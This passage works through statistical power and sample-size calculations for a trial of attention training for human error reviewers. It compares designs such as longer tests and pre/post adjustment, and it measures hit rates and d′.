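A trial with four groups would need nearly 1,600 reviewers. It would need about a third more if the researchers used a stricter significance threshold to account for comparing attention training with three other groups.

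Even this many people is too few, because a test with 20 errors gives an imprecise measure of each person's performance. The standard error of a hit rate of 0.70 is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points, so a reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run could easily score 60% or 80% on the test. In d′, the standard error is about 0.30. If true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 74% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between reviewers and the rest is noise. The trial would then need about 530 people per group.

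Doubling the test to 2,000 outputs with 40 errors would reduce this to about 460. If everyone instead took a test with 20 errors both before and after the training, and the analysis adjusted for their first score, the number would fall to about 240 per group, provided that reviewers' underlying abilities otherwise stayed the same.

The decline during a session is harder to measure. With ten errors in each half, the standard error of one reviewer's change in hit rate is about 20 points, which is larger than the 15-point fall in the earlier example. Even with 390 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between the groups' declines only if it was about four points or more, so it would often miss the effect of training that prevented a fifth of the fall, or three points.

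A smaller trial could still test whether training helps reviewers catch at least one more error in 20, a question that matters to employers. Catching one more would raise the hit rate from 0.70 to 0.75, which, with c fixed, would require a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations in d′. About 60 people per group would be enough to detect that gain, even with only one noisy test of 20 errors after the training.
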